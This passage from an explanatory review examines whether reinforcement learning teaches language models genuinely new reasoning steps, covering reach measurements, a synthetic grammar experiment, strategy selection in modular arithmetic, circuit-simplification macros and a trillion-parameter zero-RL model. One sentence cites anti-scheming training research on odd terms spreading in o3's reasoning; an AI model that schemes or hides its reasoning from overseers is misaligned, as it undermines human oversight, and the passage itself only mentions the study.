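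The strict definition of reach helps to keep the measured figure small. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model never got right but on which it left some attempts unfinished. Yang counts these problems towards finishing and reliability, not reach. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of those that the trained models got right. If Yang had counted these problems as unsolved, reach would have been 6.7 points for ProRL v2, an NVIDIA model with unusually long training, and no more than 2 points for any other model.

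There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Two models, QuestA and KnowRL, were trained with partial solutions or hints in their prompts. On the harder physics set, there were 19 problems that their starting models missed in all eight attempts and that these models solved in at least half of theirs. Yang read these one by one, and 13 held up. That is a small share of the 671 problems, and eight attempts are too few to show that the starting models could never have solved them.

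### A grammar where researchers can check every step

Studies of released models can't establish that a step was absent from pretraining, because nobody knows everything a model learned from trillions of tokens. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch in an artificial world.

The world has 20 letters, and a grammar lists one to three strings that can replace each letter. In the grammar printed in the paper, "q" can become "nd", "s" can become "iq" and "a" can become "qs". Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. During pretraining, the model saw random chains of these moves in both directions, written one per line.

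Reinforcement learning then set a task with a goal. Given a word, the model had to contract it to a particular letter. For example, it can reduce "ndiq" to "a" in three moves:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model received a reward of 1 if its moves were in the right format and ended in the target letter, even if they broke the grammar, and 0 otherwise. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and this limit defined the difficulty levels. An ordinary solution just fits on level 1, is one contraction too long on level 2, two on level 3, and so on up to level 5. Training used only levels 1 to 3.

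Because the grammar is known, the researchers could sort every contraction into one of four kinds, shown here with the same rules:

| Kind | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | nd → q | Applies one rule |
| Macro | nds → a | Applies nd → q and then qs → a in one move |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Applies nd → q and iq → s at once |
| Spurious | nds → b | Matches no sequence of rules |

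A macro or parallel contraction saves tokens, so it can make an otherwise overlong solution fit. Neither kind appeared in pretraining.

Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the harder problems, even with many attempts. There were 16 problems at each level.

| Level | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
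| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Early in training, its successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros became more common from around iteration 5,000, and by around iteration 12,500 they outnumbered primitives. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts rather than finding a new one each time.

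Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them. It improved faster at first but then levelled off. Rejection fine-tuning also led the model to try many shortcuts, but a large share of them were spurious. The researchers explain the difference by how GRPO treats failures. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and a particular move appears in $s$ of the successes and $u$ of the failures. GRPO makes the move more or less likely according to the sign of

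$$\frac{s}{n} - \frac{u}{G-n}.$$

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid move appears in one success and both failures. The share of successes containing the move minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the move. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successful attempts, so the model learns to copy the invalid move along with everything else in them.

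Whether the model developed shortcuts also depended on pretraining. When the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive contractions, the model never reliably learned macros. Adding more contractions without grouping them into runs didn't help. As in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, reinforcement learning depended on behaviours the model already had.

The researchers conclude that "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." The experiment supports this, but the zeros in the table need careful reading, because on levels 4 and 5 the pretrained model knew every rule it needed and the ordinary solution was too long for the limit. By Yang's definitions, a gain on such problems would mostly count as finishing, but the model came to finish differently in the two experiments. In one of Yang's training runs, the trained model wrote about half as many words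 such as "wait" and "actually" per solution, whereas in the grammar experiment, the model learned to do in one move what had taken several. Whether that is a new step or a faster way of taking old ones depends on how large a step is taken to be, as it did for the claim that training teaches only when to reason.

### The same test in a larger model

A macro in the grammar is a fixed string, so the model could simply have memorized the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which is roughly a hundred times larger, on simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the logic gates' names with meaningless symbols, used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to eliminate one gate at a time, and then ran GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens.

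Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing lengths beyond the limit, with 16 attempts each. A solution counted only if every step was valid, and every solution to a circuit over the limit used at least one macro.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the researchers could check whether the model had learned a general operation. In the table, ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

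| Macro | Needed during GRPO | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model transferred what it had learned to a third macro that also works by removing a part whose value never changes, but not to the fourth, which relies on a different principle. So reinforcement learning produced an operation more general than a memorized string, but only within one family of simplifications.

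This experiment gives weaker evidence than the grammar does that the operations were new to the model. Qwen3-4B is a released thinking model that was presumably trained on a good deal of Boolean algebra. The unfamiliar symbols make this knowledge harder to use, but supervised fine-tuning taught the model what the symbols mean, so it may have been able to connect them to identities it had already learned.

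### Choosing between strategies the model already knows

Other controlled experiments found no new strategies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 10. They replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols. In evaluation problems, the model must find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number. In inversion problems, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

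The model could work forwards or backwards. Working forwards from 5, adding 3 gives 8, and multiplying by 4 gives 32, which is 10 modulo 11. Working backwards from 10, which is a form of backward chaining, the model would multiply by 3 to get 8 modulo 11, then subtract 3 to get 5. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4 because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach one copy of the model only forward solutions, another only backward solutions and a third a random mixture of the two. These examples had two to five operations. They then applied GRPO on problems with six to nine. Accuracy on held-out problems of this length was:

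| Strategies taught | Problem type | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The model that knew both strategies began by choosing between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it had learned to use forward solutions for evaluation and backward solutions for inversion. This is a clear case of training teaching a model when to use what it already knows. The models that knew only one strategy never developed the other, although it would have raised their scores greatly.

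Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection and distinguish it from strategy improvement, where the model gets better at a strategy it already has. For example, the backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion. Improvement was slower than selection and required training problems harder than the supervised examples. After GRPO training on short problems, the backward-only model's overall accuracy on long problems fell from 24.5% to 18.4%.

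Selection can also make a behaviour appear to grow. When evaluation problems made up 90% of the training problems, the share of forward solutions rose to about the same level. Behaviours such as backtracking may likewise become more common during reinforcement learning because many training problems call for them.

The one-strategy models probably failed to invent the missing strategy because they had almost nothing to learn from. With 11 possible answers, guessing succeeds about 9% of the time. Accuracy on the unsuitable problem type was only 11% to 12%, so most of the correct answers that GRPO rewarded there were probably lucky guesses.

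Another experiment used chains of short problems, with each answer feeding into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the supervised examples had included two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning made no progress, even though the model could solve each part. Two of Qu's three models failed in the same way on the string puzzles.

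This seems to conflict with the grammar experiment, in which the model did combine its steps in new ways, but three differences between the settings could explain it. The grammar model already strung contractions together after pretraining and solved some of the problems slightly over the limit, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. It also trained for much longer. Macros began to rise only around iteration 5,000, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues stopped after 500 to 1,000 steps. Finally, the token limit in the grammar directly favoured shorter procedures. Nobody has varied these factors within a single experiment.

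### A trillion parameters

The largest of these studies, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion of them for each token. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, which used no worked examples, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family reached about 72%, despite training for more steps. Later stages fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the larger model's own solutions and then resumed reinforcement learning.

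Tang and colleagues list five behaviours that they say emerged without supervision:

- anthropomorphism, such as remarks like "brain fart" or "nailed it";
- structured formatting, such as numbered steps with headings;
- self-verification;
- parallel reasoning, or exploring several approaches;
- context anxiety, a name they give to one more habit of the trained model.

Calling a behaviour emergent implies that the base model lacked it or almost never showed it. For anthropomorphism and structured formatting, Tang and colleagues give excerpts from the trained model but don't count how often the base model does the same. They write that base models rarely produce step-by-step derivations because the tokens involved have very low probabilities, but reinforcement learning can amplify low probabilities. They also suspect that the anthropomorphic remarks come from internet forums in the pretraining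 data, which would mean the model inherited them from pretraining. Smaller base models from several families write out checks of their work before any reinforcement learning, so it would be surprising if Tang and colleagues' base model never did.

The 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to produce structured formatting and self-verification, but the larger model did not. This suggests that larger base models start closer to these behaviours, or find them more easily.

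*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports that unusual, hard-to-read terms became more frequent in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not released o3's base model, so outsiders can't check how often it used these terms. Using them more often is also not in itself evidence that the model gained a new ability.

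Tang and colleagues also followed Yue and colleagues' method and tracked pass@1024. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening. The early rise is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only redistributes probability among solutions the base model could already reach in a thousand attempts. But the base model tends to write short responses, and the training setup encouraged longer ones, so some of the rise may come from finishing solutions that the base model cut short. Tang and colleagues don't separate this effect from new reasoning. They describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" in pretraining and call the pretrained model's knowledge a rigid upper bound that reinforcement learning can't exceed.

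### How far the small experiments carry

These studies differ greatly in scale, and the ones that can trace individual steps most closely are the smallest:

| Study | Models | Length of reinforcement learning | Could the researchers check what the model knew beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, grammar | 12-layer transformer | More than 12,500 iterations | Yes, completely |
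| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | 500 to 1,000 steps | Mostly, through the supervised examples |
| Yang | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | From 50 steps to at least 3,000 | Only by sampling |
| Tang and colleagues | 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters | Thousands of steps | Only by sampling |

Yang's finding that reinforcement learning rarely enables a model to solve new problems is well supported on maths and physics for thinking models of up to a few billion parameters, but less certain for larger ones. In four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, reach on physics was between 0.9 and 1.3 points, higher than in any smaller model. The strict answer checker caused part of that increase by rejecting more correct answers from larger models. With a more lenient judge, the reach of the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 1.3 to 0.4 points. Yang leaves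 open whether reach grows with size.

The evidence on training length is also mixed. Across 16 of the models, the number of training steps correlated only weakly with reach (0.13), but developers also varied the data and the algorithm, which could hide an effect. ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps, had two of the five real wins on physics. The runs by Krishnamurthy and colleagues were too short to rule out that new strategies appear late, as macros did in the grammar.

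The grammar result proves that reinforcement learning can build procedures that pretraining never contained, and the circuit experiment shows something similar in a model with four billion parameters. Neither shows how often this happens on ordinary problems, where no token limit rules out the familiar solution. Even in the circuit experiment, success fell from 27 to 4 of 40 problems as the number of steps to compress grew from one to four, and the learned operations didn't extend to a different kind of simplification.

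At a trillion parameters, the rise in pass@1024 is the only direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems its base could not. The methods Yang used on small models could settle whether it does. Researchers would give Ling-2.5-1T-Base as many tokens as its trained version, collect the problems that only the trained version solves, and search the base model's failed attempts for the steps that led the trained version to the answer.
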